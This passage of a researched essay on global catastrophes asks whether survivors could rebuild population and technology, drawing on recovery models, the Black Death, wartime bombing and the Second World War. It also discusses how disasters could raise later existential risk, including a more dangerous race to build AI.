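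A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that her calculation for the first case starts with four billion people, even though she expects about 99% of them to die in the fighting. Correcting this makes the first case more dangerous than she calculated. It may not change her conclusion, however, because she thinks extinction is fairly unlikely even in the third case, which starts with only 800,000 people.

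These are rough judgments. Rodriguez reports spending one to ten hours on each of several main questions and calls the work a first step. Others have used her guesses in their own estimates. For example, *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, an analysis of risks in this century, combines them with forecasts from the website Metaculus, so the uncertainty in her guesses carries over to its results.

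### What survivors could rebuild with

People could avoid extinction and still never regain modern technology. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez guesses that regaining it would take a couple of thousand years at most. Humans survived at least 100,000 years of natural dangers before they had any advanced technology, so they would probably survive another 2,000.

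She is optimistic largely because survivors, unlike earlier generations, would inherit tools, machines and perhaps some of the world's roughly 120,000 libraries. Books might rot within years in a humid climate but last for centuries in a dry one. Losing specialists would matter less than it seems, because the most useful knowledge tends to be the most widespread. A small population might have no brain surgeons, but it would probably still know that germs cause disease.

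In the nineteenth century, Japan modernised quickly by sending people abroad to study foreign machines and bring some home to take apart. But Japan had a large, organised population and could visit working factories, while survivors of a collapse might have only rusting examples. The same interview also includes cases where having an example to copy was not enough. Roman concrete was still standing, but according to Rodriguez nobody used concrete in the modern way until about 1800. One group of Tasmanians apparently lost the ability to make fire and had to fetch it from their neighbours. In a small population, few pupils learn each skill, so the next generation may have nobody as good as the last generation's best teacher.

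Fuel is a more serious concern. The Industrial Revolution began with coal that people could reach with simple tools, and much of that coal is gone. Rodriguez replies that one surface mine, which she thinks is in Montana, holds more coal than the world used in the first 60 or 70 years of the Industrial Revolution. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood, as Brazil does on a large scale. But one mine could help only people nearby, and charcoal requires a lot of forest.

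Even if coal were plentiful, burning it would add to the warming that earlier generations had caused. To stop burning it, the survivors would need solar panels, nuclear reactors or something similar, and making these might require industries that only a very large population could support. In Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez agrees that this is one of the most plausible routes to stagnation.

An EA Forum commenter describes another obstacle, an economy based on scavenging. When it is easier to strip an old factory for metal than to make anything in it, people learn few useful skills, and armed groups fight over what is left. The commenter says this happened to some extent after the Soviet Union broke up. Leftover goods could keep survivors alive in the first years but slow recovery later.

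Population might return faster than technology. At 2.2% a year, the record growth rate of the 1960s, a population reduced by 90% would regain its former size in about a century. Rodriguez also gives a slower estimate of 240 years for a farming society, which implies growth of nearly 1% a year. At 0.1% a year, recovery would take 2,300 years. All three figures assume that the population would keep growing until it had recovered.

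### Whether the population would return

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025) question that assumption in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They accept that every good life counts equally, whenever it is lived, and that most lives are still to come. But they object to the claim that population returns to its earlier path after any disaster short of extinction. They test this claim in three standard economic models of how many children people have. The table shows what each model predicts if a disaster kills half the population but leaves buildings, machines and land intact.

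| Model | What determines family size | Population in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Customs about how many children to have | Half of what it would have been |
| Malthusian | Natural resources available per person | Back to its former limit |
| Barro-Becker | Parents' wealth and wages | Less than half of what it would have been |

In the first model, the disaster doesn't change how many children people have, so the population may grow but never reaches the size it would have had otherwise. In the second, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, so they become richer and have larger families until the population reaches that limit again. Of the three models, only this one always leads to recovery.

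In the third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a disaster has two opposing effects on how many children people have. Survivors are richer, which encourages them to have children, but labour is scarce, so wages rise and parents give up more income for each hour of childcare. Alexandrie and Eden calculate that the first effect partly repairs the loss when a disaster kills less than about 13% of people. Above that level, the second effect dominates and the loss grows over time. The effect is greatest when a disaster kills about 35% of people, which leaves the long-run population more than 80% lower than it would have been. They caution that their calculation shows only that this outcome is possible.

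Another of their results, which requires no such calculation, is that a nuclear war could permanently reduce the population. Suppose the war kills half of all people and destroys half of all factories, houses and machines. Each survivor then has as much capital as before, so wages and wealth per person stay the same, and so do parents' reasons for having children. The population therefore remains half of what it would have been. The result assumes that capital can substitute for natural resources. If resources set a fixed limit, the loss would be permanent only if the disaster also destroyed some of them, such as farmland.

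To work out what this means for priorities, Alexandrie and Eden divide the share of the long-run population that a disaster removes by the share of living people it kills:

long-term value ratio = proportional loss in the long run / proportional loss now

Extinction removes everyone in both cases, so its ratio is 1. A disaster that kills half of humanity also has a ratio of 1 if the population stays half as large, and 0 if the population recovers fully and quickly.

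The ratio matters because governments already spend money to protect living people. In a population of eight billion, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight expected lives. A cut of two in a billion in the chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity saves the same number. Governments that wanted to save as many living people as possible would adjust their spending until these two reductions cost the same. A donor who cared about the distant future could then choose between them by comparing their ratios. The two reductions are equally good for the long run if the population never regains its losses, but only the first helps if it always does.

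Even in the Malthusian model, preventing extinction is not uniquely valuable. If resources limit the population, a permanent increase in resources also permanently increases the number of people. Alexandrie and Eden therefore argue that preventing extinction may be as valuable as its supporters claim, but that other projects could be as valuable per dollar.

Alexandrie and Eden illustrate this with a deliberately odd example. A donor saves a life by spending about $5,000 on mosquito nets, then invests about $40,000 more so that the extra person does not reduce the capital available to everyone else. If the population stayed larger by the same proportion for ever, and 10²⁴ people would otherwise live in the future, each $100 would add about 275 billion future lives. That is over a thousand times a published estimate for biosecurity spending. They do not recommend the scheme, because the result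 requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely.

There are several good objections to relying on these models. Malthus's account fits modern countries badly, since fertility has fallen as incomes have risen and is below replacement in most rich and middle-income countries. But a collapse might return survivors to conditions in which food limited their numbers, and then recovery would be more likely than today's birth rates suggest. The models also assume that people's reasons for having children stay much the same for thousands of years, but customs could change, or people might create digital minds, whose numbers would not depend on human fertility.

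The argument about spending assumes that governments spend something on every risk and have divided the money well. If they ignore the most extreme risks, as Shulman suggested they sometimes do, preventing extinction could still be an unusually good use of money. Donors also usually can't buy protection against disasters of only one size. Better pandemic preparation makes mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks less likely, so the difference between "preventing extinction" and "preventing lesser disasters" is smaller than the ratios imply.

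The models concern population size, and a smaller population with good lives and advanced technology might still have an excellent future. However, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue in the same book that technological progress depends on population. If so, a permanent loss of people would also slow the recovery of technology, or prevent some of it.

### Facing the same dangers again

A civilisation that regained today's population and technology would also regain the ability to destroy itself. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* allows for this by counting a rebuilt society as "industrial" only while it lacks weapons, such as nuclear bombs, that could send it back to an earlier stage. A society that recovered to the industrial stage would still have to survive the dangerous period after it developed such weapons.

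The fruit-picking model estimates how likely they would be to succeed. It compares humanity to people who live on the apples of an enormously tall tree. The first civilisation picks the apples near the ground, so the next needs longer ladders to get the same amount of food. In the same way, each civilisation uses up the coal, oil and metal ores that are easiest to reach, and the next one develops more slowly. The chance that civilisation number k gets through its dangerous period without collapsing is

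(1 − r)^(N × fᵏ⁻¹)

Here r is the yearly chance that civilisation destroys itself, and N is the number of years the first civilisation needs to get from the first such weapons to safety, defined in the model as settling other star systems. Each collapse multiplies the time needed by f. In the table, N is set at 120 years, which is optimistic, and the present civilisation has already survived 80 of them since 1945.

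| Civilisation | Chance of success if r is 0.1% | Chance of success if r is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| The present one | 96% | 89% |
| Rebuilt, and just as fast (f = 1) | 89% | 70% |
| Rebuilt, and 1.4 times as slow | 84% | 60% |
| Rebuilt, and 4 times as slow | 62% | 24% |
| Rebuilt, and 16 times as slow | 15% | 0.3% |

In the second row, recovery is complete and the rebuilt civilisation is no slower, but its chance of success is still lower because it has to live through the first 80 dangerous years again. In the bottom row, a single collapse does most of the harm that extinction would. With r at 0.1%, it cuts the chance of success from 96% to 15%, which is about 84% of the loss from extinction.

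A civilisation that fails could try again. If every collapse is followed by recovery and later attempts are no slower, one of them will eventually succeed, so a collapse only delays success. If each attempt instead takes four times as long as the one before, a third civilisation has a 15% chance of succeeding when r is 0.1%. Including this third attempt raises the survivors' overall chance from 62% to about 67%, and a fourth would add almost nothing.

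The result depends heavily on f, which nobody knows even roughly. Rodriguez and Shulman have suggested that later civilisations might develop as easily as ours, or more easily, because so much refined metal would be available. If inherited knowledge and materials halved the time needed, a rebuilt civilisation would have a 94% chance when r is 0.1%, almost as good as the present one. But much of the metal would corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years, and every round of recycling would lose some more. A quick recovery could make good use of what remained, but far less would be left for one that took Rodriguez's couple of thousand years.

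The yearly risk could also change, since survivors might be more careful with the technology that caused the disaster, or might live among hostile states that were less careful with it. The model leaves out the quality of life in the societies it counts as successful, and those societies might have different values or rulers from ours. It also does not show that settling other stars would make a civilisation safe.

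The model can considerably change the result of Beckstead's calculation. Suppose again that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and that 97% of such disasters end in recovery. If recovery restored humanity's full prospects, the risk to the long-run future would be 0.3%. But if the rebuilt civilisation had an 84% chance of success, compared with 96% for the present one, the disaster would reduce the future's expected value by about 15%. The risk would then be 1.5%, five times as high, even with the same chance of recovery.

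## What the Black Death, the world wars and past pandemics changed

Civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so estimates of how it would recover rest on models and judgment. The closest cases are plagues and wars that killed millions of people but left survivors who recorded what happened next. Researchers have used them to study how fast damaged places recover and whether disasters cause changes that last beyond the recovery.

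### The size of past disasters

Death tolls are very uncertain even for the most famous disasters. *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics?* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2020) gives a range of 75 to 200 million for the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347. The other rows use commonly cited ranges, and the shares assume a world population of about 400 million in the 1340s, 1.8 billion in 1918 and 2.3 billion in 1940.

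| Disaster | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 75 to 200 million | 19% to 50% |
| First World War | 15 to 22 million | About 1% |
| Influenza of 1918 | 17 to 100 million | 1% to 6% |
| Second World War | 50 to 85 million | 2% to 4% |

Even the lower figure for the Black Death may be too high. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the death rate in Europe at about 40%, and other estimates range from 30% to 60%. If Europe had 80 million people, 40% is 32 million deaths. For the lower figure to be right, the other deaths must have occurred in regions where nobody can make a reliable estimate. There is little evidence that the plague reached India, and historians disagree about China. If most of Asia escaped, the share of the world's population that died could be nearer to one in ten.

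*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, or about two per century. All were wars, famines or epidemics. The frequency of such events falls roughly in proportion to the share of people killed, which suggests that an event killing 10% happens once every five centuries. Extending the rule to a disaster that kills half of humanity gives one every 2,500 years, but there is no clear case to check this against, and the rule doesn't account for nuclear weapons.

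None of the four disasters closely resembles a severe nuclear winter, which in Xia's worst case would starve about 80% of the world's people. The Black Death comes closest in the share of people killed, at least within Europe, but it left buildings, fields and livestock intact, and most survivors were farmers who could feed themselves. The Second World War destroyed cities and factories, but about 97% of the world's people survived it, and undamaged countries could send food, machinery and loans to damaged ones. A nuclear winter would combine heavy loss of life with ruined cities and years of failed harvests, and few countries would have anything to spare. Climate change would be much slower than any of the four disasters, and none of them involved anything like an AI takeover.

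### Bombed cities and districts

The best evidence of fast recovery comes from Japan. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War and destroyed about half of the built-up area of the typical target. One raid on Tokyo, on the night of 9 March 1945, killed at least 80,000 people. But about 80% of Japan's cities escaped almost untouched, some because they were out of range and some because American commanders were saving them for an atomic bomb. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, compared the bombed cities with the spared ones to test whether the damage lasted.

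They compared 303 cities and measured each city's share of Japan's population. For each city, they took the part of its wartime decline that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain, then asked how much of this the city regained after 1947:

growth after the war = b × growth during the war + other factors

Bombed cities never regain their lost share if b is 0 and regain all of it if b is −1. The estimate for 1960 was −1.05, a full recovery within 15 years of the war. But some bombed cities had been growing quickly before the war and might have grown anyway. Allowing for this changes the 1960 estimate to −0.76, or about three quarters of the losses regained. By 1965 it was −1.03, a full recovery.

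Most of the people who left bombed cities were refugees, and many may have gone home. In the cities with casualties, the bombing killed only about 1% of residents on average. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are better tests of recovery from deaths, because the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of people in Hiroshima and 8.5% in Nagasaki. Both cities returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most cities.

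Davis and Weinstein think cities recovered because their natural advantages, such as a harbour or a river, survived the bombs. But *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a study of individual blocks in Hiroshima, found that the features of the location that researchers could measure do not explain why the destroyed centre was the main hub of business again within five years. People may have returned partly because they expected others to do so. If so, recovery depends on shared expectations that a worse disaster could destroy.

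According to *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, Tokyo recovered overall from the firebombing, but slightly worse social and economic conditions persisted for some residents for decades. A study that looks only at Tokyo as a whole would miss these differences.

Vietnam is a harder test because it was much poorer than Japan. American forces dropped at least three times as great a weight of bombs on Indochina as they had used in the Second World War. A tenth of Vietnam's districts received about 70% of the bombs, missiles and rockets. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 districts to test whether the bombing had created poverty traps, meaning places too poor to save and invest enough to recover.

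Comparing bombed districts with others could mislead if American commanders had chosen poor districts as targets. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, to predict how heavily it was bombed. Bombing was heaviest near the border, which foreign powers had fixed in 1954 for reasons that had little to do with local incomes.

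They found no lasting harm to poverty rates, household spending, electricity supply, literacy or population density in 1999–2002, about 25 years after the war. Their estimates of how an average amount of bombing changed the 1999 poverty rate, which was 41% overall, range from a fall of 1.9 percentage points to a rise of 3.5. The heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, then grew faster and caught up. The journal has since published a correction to the paper, so its exact figures call for some caution.

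Government investment probably helped the worst-hit areas recover, but that required a functioning state with resources to invest. Poverty remained high in Quang Tri province, where only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped the bombs, which hints that the very heaviest bombing did have lasting effects. Neighbouring Laos was also bombed intensely in the same American air war, and *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) concludes that the bombing did lasting damage to economic growth.

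These comparisons measure how bombed places did relative to others in the same country, so they cannot detect harm that affected the whole country equally. That limit matters more for a global catastrophe. In 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. Miguel and Roland suggest that Vietnam might have been much richer without the war, but its government and economic policies also differed from its neighbours'. Organski and Kugler, whom they cite, found that whole economies returned to their earlier growth trends 15 to 20 years after the world wars. However, those economies recovered in a world where other countries had escaped most of the damage.

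### The Black Death and later pandemics

The death rate in the Black Death varied almost at random from town to town, with no clear connection to a town's size, density or trade. It was about 80% in Trento and 45% in nearby Verona, for example. This makes the plague useful for research, because towns that lost many people were otherwise much like towns that lost few.

Koyama, Jedwab and Johnson, in *Pandemics, Places, and Populations*, found that cities regained their pre-plague populations within two centuries on average, but recovery varied widely. Hamburg grew quickly after the plague, while Winchester never recovered. Cities on coasts, rivers or old Roman roads tended to do better.

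Cities recovered from the Black Death mainly by drawing people from elsewhere. Deaths usually exceeded births in medieval cities, so newcomers had to come from the countryside. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. England had about five million people in 1300 and three million in 1500, according to figures that Jedwab and colleagues cite. A typical European city could therefore regain its old size while a whole country was still 40% smaller. After a disaster that hit every region, migration could refill some cities but could not replace humanity's losses.

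The effect on wages also lasted for generations. In England, real wages (wages adjusted for prices) fell by about 20% in the first two years as markets broke down. They then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century because workers were scarce, and fell again as the population recovered. This is roughly what Malthus's account predicts. In Spain, however, income per person fell after the plague, apparently because the country was thinly populated and had lost too many people to support its trade. Wealth in Europe became more equal. The richest tenth's share fell from 65–70% in the early fourteenth century to about 50% by 1450, but inequality rose again in the sixteenth century.

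Changes to institutions may have lasted longer. Many peasants in western Europe were serfs, who owed labour to a lord and could not freely leave. When labour became scarce, landowners tried to hold wages down by law, as in England from 1349, but workers could earn more by moving and paying the fines. Serfdom declined in western Europe but not in eastern Europe. Egypt's farms depended on irrigation works that needed a large workforce to maintain. With too few people, the works decayed, harvests fell, and real wages in Cairo fell too. The plague could therefore leave workers better or worse off, depending on how people farmed and who held power.

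The boldest claim is that the plague helped to make Europe rich. Jedwab and colleagues describe a model by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth of how this could have happened. In their model, higher wages let people buy more manufactured goods, which craftsmen made in cities, so the cities grew. City life was unhealthy, wars were common, and the plague kept returning, so enough people died to stop the population from growing back and pushing wages down. In a second model, landowners who were short of workers switched from crops to sheep and cattle. This gave women more paid work, so they married later and had fewer children.

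Critics point out that late marriage was also common in parts of central Europe whose economies stagnated. There is also evidence of it among poorer people in England a century before the plague, so the plague can at most have strengthened the custom.

Jedwab and colleagues offer some numerical support for the link to growth. Across 15 countries, a 40% death rate is associated with a rise of 6 to 10 percentage points in the share of people living in cities between 1300 and 1750. But that share rose by only about 5 points in Europe as a whole, so if the estimate is taken literally, the plague explains more than the entire increase. The sample is also small, and much else happened in those 450 years, including the conquest of the Americas. There is good evidence that the plague raised wages, but much weaker evidence that it led to the Industrial Revolution.

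Jordà and colleagues studied 19 pandemics that each killed at least 100,000 people, using records of European interest rates from the fourteenth century onwards. They estimated that about 20 years after a pandemic ended, the underlying real interest rate was some 1.5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. After 40 years it was still about one point lower, though by then the difference could have been due to chance. Real wages in Britain were about 10% higher after 40 years.

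Wars had the opposite effect and kept interest rates higher for about 30 years. This is probably because wars destroy buildings and tools as well as killing workers, which makes capital scarce, while pandemics leave plenty of capital for the survivors. Leaving out the Black Death and the 1918 influenza made little difference to the results for pandemics. However, Jordà and colleagues counted every pandemic equally because the death tolls are so uncertain, so their results cannot show whether a pandemic ten times as deadly would have larger or longer-lasting effects.

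### Whether the lasting effects are real

Many other economists have found that present differences between places match differences from centuries ago. Some of these findings may be statistical illusions. In *Understanding Persistence*, Morgan Kelly applied three basic checks to 25 such studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

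Nearby places resemble one another, which can make a comparison between them look more certain than it is. Suppose a researcher compares 100 districts and finds that those an empire once ruled are poorer today. If neighbouring districts have similar soil, language and roads, the 100 districts may contain only as much information as ten independent ones. The uncertainty is then √10, or about 3.2, times as large as it seems. A result reported as five times its uncertainty is really only 1.6 times as large, which could easily be chance. Smooth trends across a map cause a similar problem. If the north of a country is richer and more Protestant than the south, Protestantism will seem to be connected with wealth, and so will anything else that varies from north to south.

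Slides on the same work, *Understanding persistence* (2020), report that 14 of the 25 studies claimed results that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. Kelly suspects that these results are too good to be true. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) proposes a placebo test that replaces the historical cause with random numbers, arranged so that nearby places have similar values. If the random numbers often predict today's differences as well as the real history does, the original finding is poor evidence that history was the cause.

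The past may still have lasting effects despite this criticism. An estimate that falls by half may still be large, and one that is no longer statistically significant may still be correct. Removing smooth trends can also remove a real effect, because an empire or a religion often spreads smoothly across a map. The criticism is weaker where the cause varied sharply between neighbours, as the plague's death rate did between Trento and Verona. It is stronger for the comparison of 15 countries, which has few cases and many shared trends.

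Underestimating uncertainty can also make a finding of no effect look more precise than it is. Miguel and Roland checked for this by allowing for links between nearby districts, and their results hardly changed. Interest rates pose a similar problem because rates in one decade resemble those in the next. Jordà and colleagues tried to deal with this by accounting for earlier rates and, separately, for overlapping pandemics, but they had only 19 events to study.

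It is also hard to tell whether a disaster changed a society's future or only exposed differences that would have continued without it. During the Black Death, people in many European towns blamed Jews for the disease and killed or expelled them. Voigtländer and Voth found that German towns with such attacks were more likely to support the Nazi party in the 1920s. This may show that prejudice can survive for nearly six centuries, but they treat the plague as having revealed hatred that was already there. If they are right, the plague did not create the prejudice that persisted.

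### The Second World War and the political order

We can learn little from Tokyo's recovery about whether the Second World War changed the course of history. By 1965 a Japanese city might have had the same share of the national population as it would have had without the bombing, but the country had a new constitution and an American alliance, and the world had nuclear weapons. Four changes show how hard it is to tell what the war caused.

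| Change | Already under way before 1939 | What the war probably decided | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Physicists had discovered fission | When they arrived, who had them first and their use on cities | Still in place |
| United Nations | The League of Nations existed | Which states got permanent seats and a veto | Still in place |
| Decolonisation | Independence movements were strong in several colonies | The speed, and how some colonies became independent | Largely complete |
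| Division of Europe | Little sign of this particular division | Most of it, including where the line ran | Ended by 1991 |

Nuclear weapons would probably have come without the Second World War. Scientists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. But the American project to build one was very expensive, and a government at peace probably would not have paid for it so soon. A delay of ten or twenty years could have mattered a great deal. For example, two rivals might have developed the bomb at the same time, before anyone had seen what it did to a city. That might have made both sides more reckless, or it might have made it easier to agree on a ban.

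Some kind of international organisation also seems likely, but the League of Nations is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because governments founded it after another world war. The form of the United Nations clearly reflects who won in 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China received permanent seats on the Security Council, and each can veto a change to the organisation's charter. The same five seats remain more than 80 years later, although different governments now hold China's and the Soviet Union's. The arrangement has lasted because the winners can veto their own removal, which makes it a modest example of lock-in.

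Decolonisation has more cases to compare. In 1934 the United States passed a law promising the Philippines independence after a transition of about ten years, and the country became independent in 1946, much as planned. The Second World War therefore seems to have made little difference to the date. It mattered more in Indonesia, where Japan drove out the Dutch in 1942 and nationalists declared independence two days after Japan announced its surrender. Portugal stayed neutral and kept its African colonies until the mid-1970s, which suggests that the war hastened the end of other empires. But Portugal's empire ended too, so the war may have changed when empires ended more than whether they did. The comparison is imperfect because the collapse of the other empires encouraged rebels in Portugal's colonies.

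The division of Europe is the clearest result of the war. It followed largely from where Soviet and Western armies stood in 1945, and it is hard to see how the same line could have appeared without them. But it was also the first of the four changes to end, so how much a change depended on the war is a poor guide to how long it would last.

A historian trying to judge what would have happened anyway can look for trends, laws and plans from before the war, and for places the war affected less. They can also ask how many separate routes could have led to the same result. Several countries could have built a nuclear bomb, so no single decision was likely to prevent it forever, whereas only one set of events gave the five permanent members of the UN Security Council their vetoes. People tend to see events as inevitable once they have happened, so forecasts from the 1930s are better evidence than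 explanations written afterwards.

Even with these methods, the main obstacle remains that there is only one world to study. Miguel and Roland could compare bombed districts with other districts, but nobody can compare the world in 1945 with how it would have been without the war. Conclusions about the whole political order therefore depend much more on judgment than conclusions about the growth of cities do.

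The number of deaths is also a poor guide to political change. The Second World War probably killed a far smaller share of humanity than the Black Death, but within a few years it had changed which states dominated the world and what weapons they held. A disaster with little lasting effect on population could therefore still have a large, lasting effect on who holds power, which is especially relevant to AI takeover.

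### From centuries to longer periods

Even a perfect study of the past 80 years could not show that a disaster's effect will last for ever. The table assumes that the effect halves over some fixed period, and shows how much would remain after 80 years (roughly the time since the Second World War), 700 years (a little more than the time since the Black Death) and 10,000 years.

| Time for the effect to halve | Left after 80 years | Left after 700 years | Left after 10,000 years |
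|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 57% | 0.8% | Almost nothing |
| 1,000 years | 95% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 years | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After 80 years, the last three rows are nearly impossible to tell apart. Evidence from the Black Death could in principle rule out the first row for some of the plague's effects, but historians cannot measure those effects precisely enough to separate the last two rows. The record is therefore consistent both with an effect that almost vanishes within 100,000 years and with one that lasts indefinitely. It also does not establish that all such effects eventually fade.

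The longest record in these studies is Davis and Weinstein's 8,000 years of evidence on the population density of Japan's regions. The ranking of regions in the year 725 is a good guide to their ranking in 1998, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. For the Stone Age the correlation is only 0.31. The ranking probably persisted because plains, rivers and coasts stayed where they were, not because any one event had effects for thousands of years.

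Studies of past disasters can show that cities often recover within decades and that some effects on wages and institutions last for centuries, but even 8,000 years is less than 1% of a million. Anyone who claims that a disaster would change the next million years must also explain what would keep the change in place after the people, governments and technologies of its time had gone.

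## How a disaster could change the long-run future without ending civilisation

A disaster may have permanent consequences even if its direct effects fade within a few centuries. It might make a later existential catastrophe more likely, and the effects of that catastrophe would last. It might also change who holds power, and what they want, shortly before they make arrangements that are very hard to undo.

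### Existential risk factors

Ord took the idea of an existential risk factor from public health. High blood pressure may do a person no harm for years, but it makes a stroke more likely, and a disaster can make an existential catastrophe more likely in a similar way. The added risk is

P(disaster) × [P(later existential catastrophe, if the disaster happens) − P(later existential catastrophe, if it does not)]

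Suppose a war has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the later risk from 10% to 15%. The war then adds 0.2 × 5, or one percentage point, to the total risk, making it 11% instead of 10%. Preventing the war would do about as much for the long-run future as removing a separate danger with a 1% chance of causing extinction, even if the war itself could never kill everyone.

Ord guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk in the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, that tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, roughly 17 times his estimate for nuclear war as a direct cause of existential catastrophe.

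The formula applies only if the war causes the extra risk. Wars are more likely when governments are already hostile, and that hostility could be dangerous even without a war. If the hostile governments in the example would have faced a 13% risk anyway, the fighting adds only two percentage points, and the war's contribution falls from one percentage point to 0.4. A ceasefire that left the governments hostile would not remove the risk that comes from their hostility.

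How much these indirect effects matter depends on how often a disaster would leave survivors. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the distant future, quotes a 2008 survey in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). The table gives the survey's median answers for this century. The last column, calculated from them, shows how much a disaster with survivors would have to raise later existential risk to match the direct risk of extinction.

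| Disaster | Chance of over a billion deaths | Chance of extinction | Rise in later risk needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 30% | 4% | 15 points |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 11 points |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 25 points |
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1 point |

On these figures, a natural pandemic would do most of its long-run harm indirectly if it raised later risk by even two percentage points. An engineered pandemic would do most of its long-run harm by causing extinction directly, unless its aftermath was extremely unstable. But the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, describes the survey as informal, with 19 participants, so the figures are little more than the opinions of a few specialists.

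### War, climate stress and the race to build AI

Tomasik thinks disasters endanger the future mainly by making war more likely. In wartime, governments pay for rapid technical progress, accept risks to get a weapon first, and find it hard to cooperate with their enemies. The American atomic bomb project employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. India developed nuclear weapons after its conflict with China, and Pakistan began its own programme after losing a war to India in 1971. Tomasik fears that rival states would build advanced AI the same way, using whatever design worked soonest.

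Tomasik expected governments to build or at least control advanced AI systems, because he doubted that armed forces would leave them to private companies. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to develop leading systems without a war between great powers. A race can evidently begin in peacetime, so a war might add less risk than Tomasik's argument suggests. A war could still make the race more dangerous. A company that falls behind loses customers, but a government at war might fear losing the country. It would also be unlikely to let outsiders investigate its accidents as OpenAI let METR do in 2026.

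Climate change would act through a longer chain of causes. Suppose warming raises the chance of the war in the earlier example from 20% to 22%. The war would add five percentage points to later risk, so warming would add 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 percentage points. This is one in 1,000, the same as Ord's estimate of the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe. If his estimate covers only the direct routes, including the effect on war would double the estimated risk from climate change. But nobody has good evidence that warming would raise the chance of war by two points, and the effect could be close to zero. Great powers might also respond to shared climate damage by cooperating more.

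One disaster can also remove the protection against another without causing a war. In Kemp's example, a pandemic stops the spraying of reflective particles that were limiting global warming.

### Whether a disaster would buy time

Like Beckstead, Tomasik thinks a disaster could help by delaying dangerous technology, but he also gives reasons to expect harm. Richer societies can monitor new technology better, more of their citizens have time to think about its dangers, and groups tend to be less hostile when everyone is gaining. He finds the overall effect very unclear.

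Economists and philosophers have debated whether faster economic growth makes the future safer. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that it does. Aschenbrenner supposes that humanity is passing through a dangerous period, after which the yearly risk will fall to nearly zero. Faster growth would shorten the period, so a disaster that slowed growth would prolong it. Greaves and Tarsney consider this argument inconclusive. The risk from AI may depend on the values of the governments and companies that dominate when it arrives, and if those values are improving, a later arrival is safer.

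That reply is weaker as a defence of delay by disaster, since hunger and revenge after a nuclear war might make people's values worse. Suppose a disaster delays advanced AI by 20 years, during which other dangers carry a total existential risk of 0.05% a year. The wait adds about one percentage point of risk. If the arrival of AI would have carried a 10% risk, the delay must reduce this to about 9% to break even. If the disaster left governments so hostile that the risk from AI rose to 12%, the total risk would be about three points higher than without the disaster.

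A limited war that frightened governments but left laboratories and chip factories standing might bring dangerous technology sooner. Tomasik expects a new cold war to speed up AI development, much as the space race led governments to spend more on scientific education. A war that destroyed the factories would delay the technology, but would also kill far more people and make recovery less certain.

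### Compromise after a disaster

Even if humanity avoids every existential catastrophe, how well its future goes could depend on who shapes it. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Tomasik argues that groups with different values can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for complete control. Tolerance, democracy, trade and stable institutions make compromise easier. He worries that a catastrophe would weaken all of these just when governments needed to agree on how to develop AI.

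In an invented example, two rival blocs can either race for control of advanced AI or agree to share it. Racing has an expected value of 40 to each bloc, and sharing is worth 60 to each if both keep the agreement. A bloc that keeps it gets nothing if the other secretly breaks it. If each bloc thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will cheat, sharing is worth 60 × 0.8, or 48, which beats racing. If a war raises that suspected chance to 40%, sharing is worth only 36, and both blocs race. The war causes the race only by reducing trust, since each side's goals and the value of an honest agreement stay the same.

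Tomasik suggests that a future that began with an AI race might be 10% to 1,000% worse than one that began carefully, though this range is too wide to serve as an estimate. It exceeds 100% because he thinks a badly made AI system could create vast suffering, which would be worse than an empty future.

He also argues that present societies are unusually humane by historical standards, so if a disaster forced people to start again, the result would be unpredictable. It might be a kinder civilisation or a technologically advanced dictatorship. Frightened and hungry people would have less sympathy for others, especially for unfamiliar beings such as digital minds.

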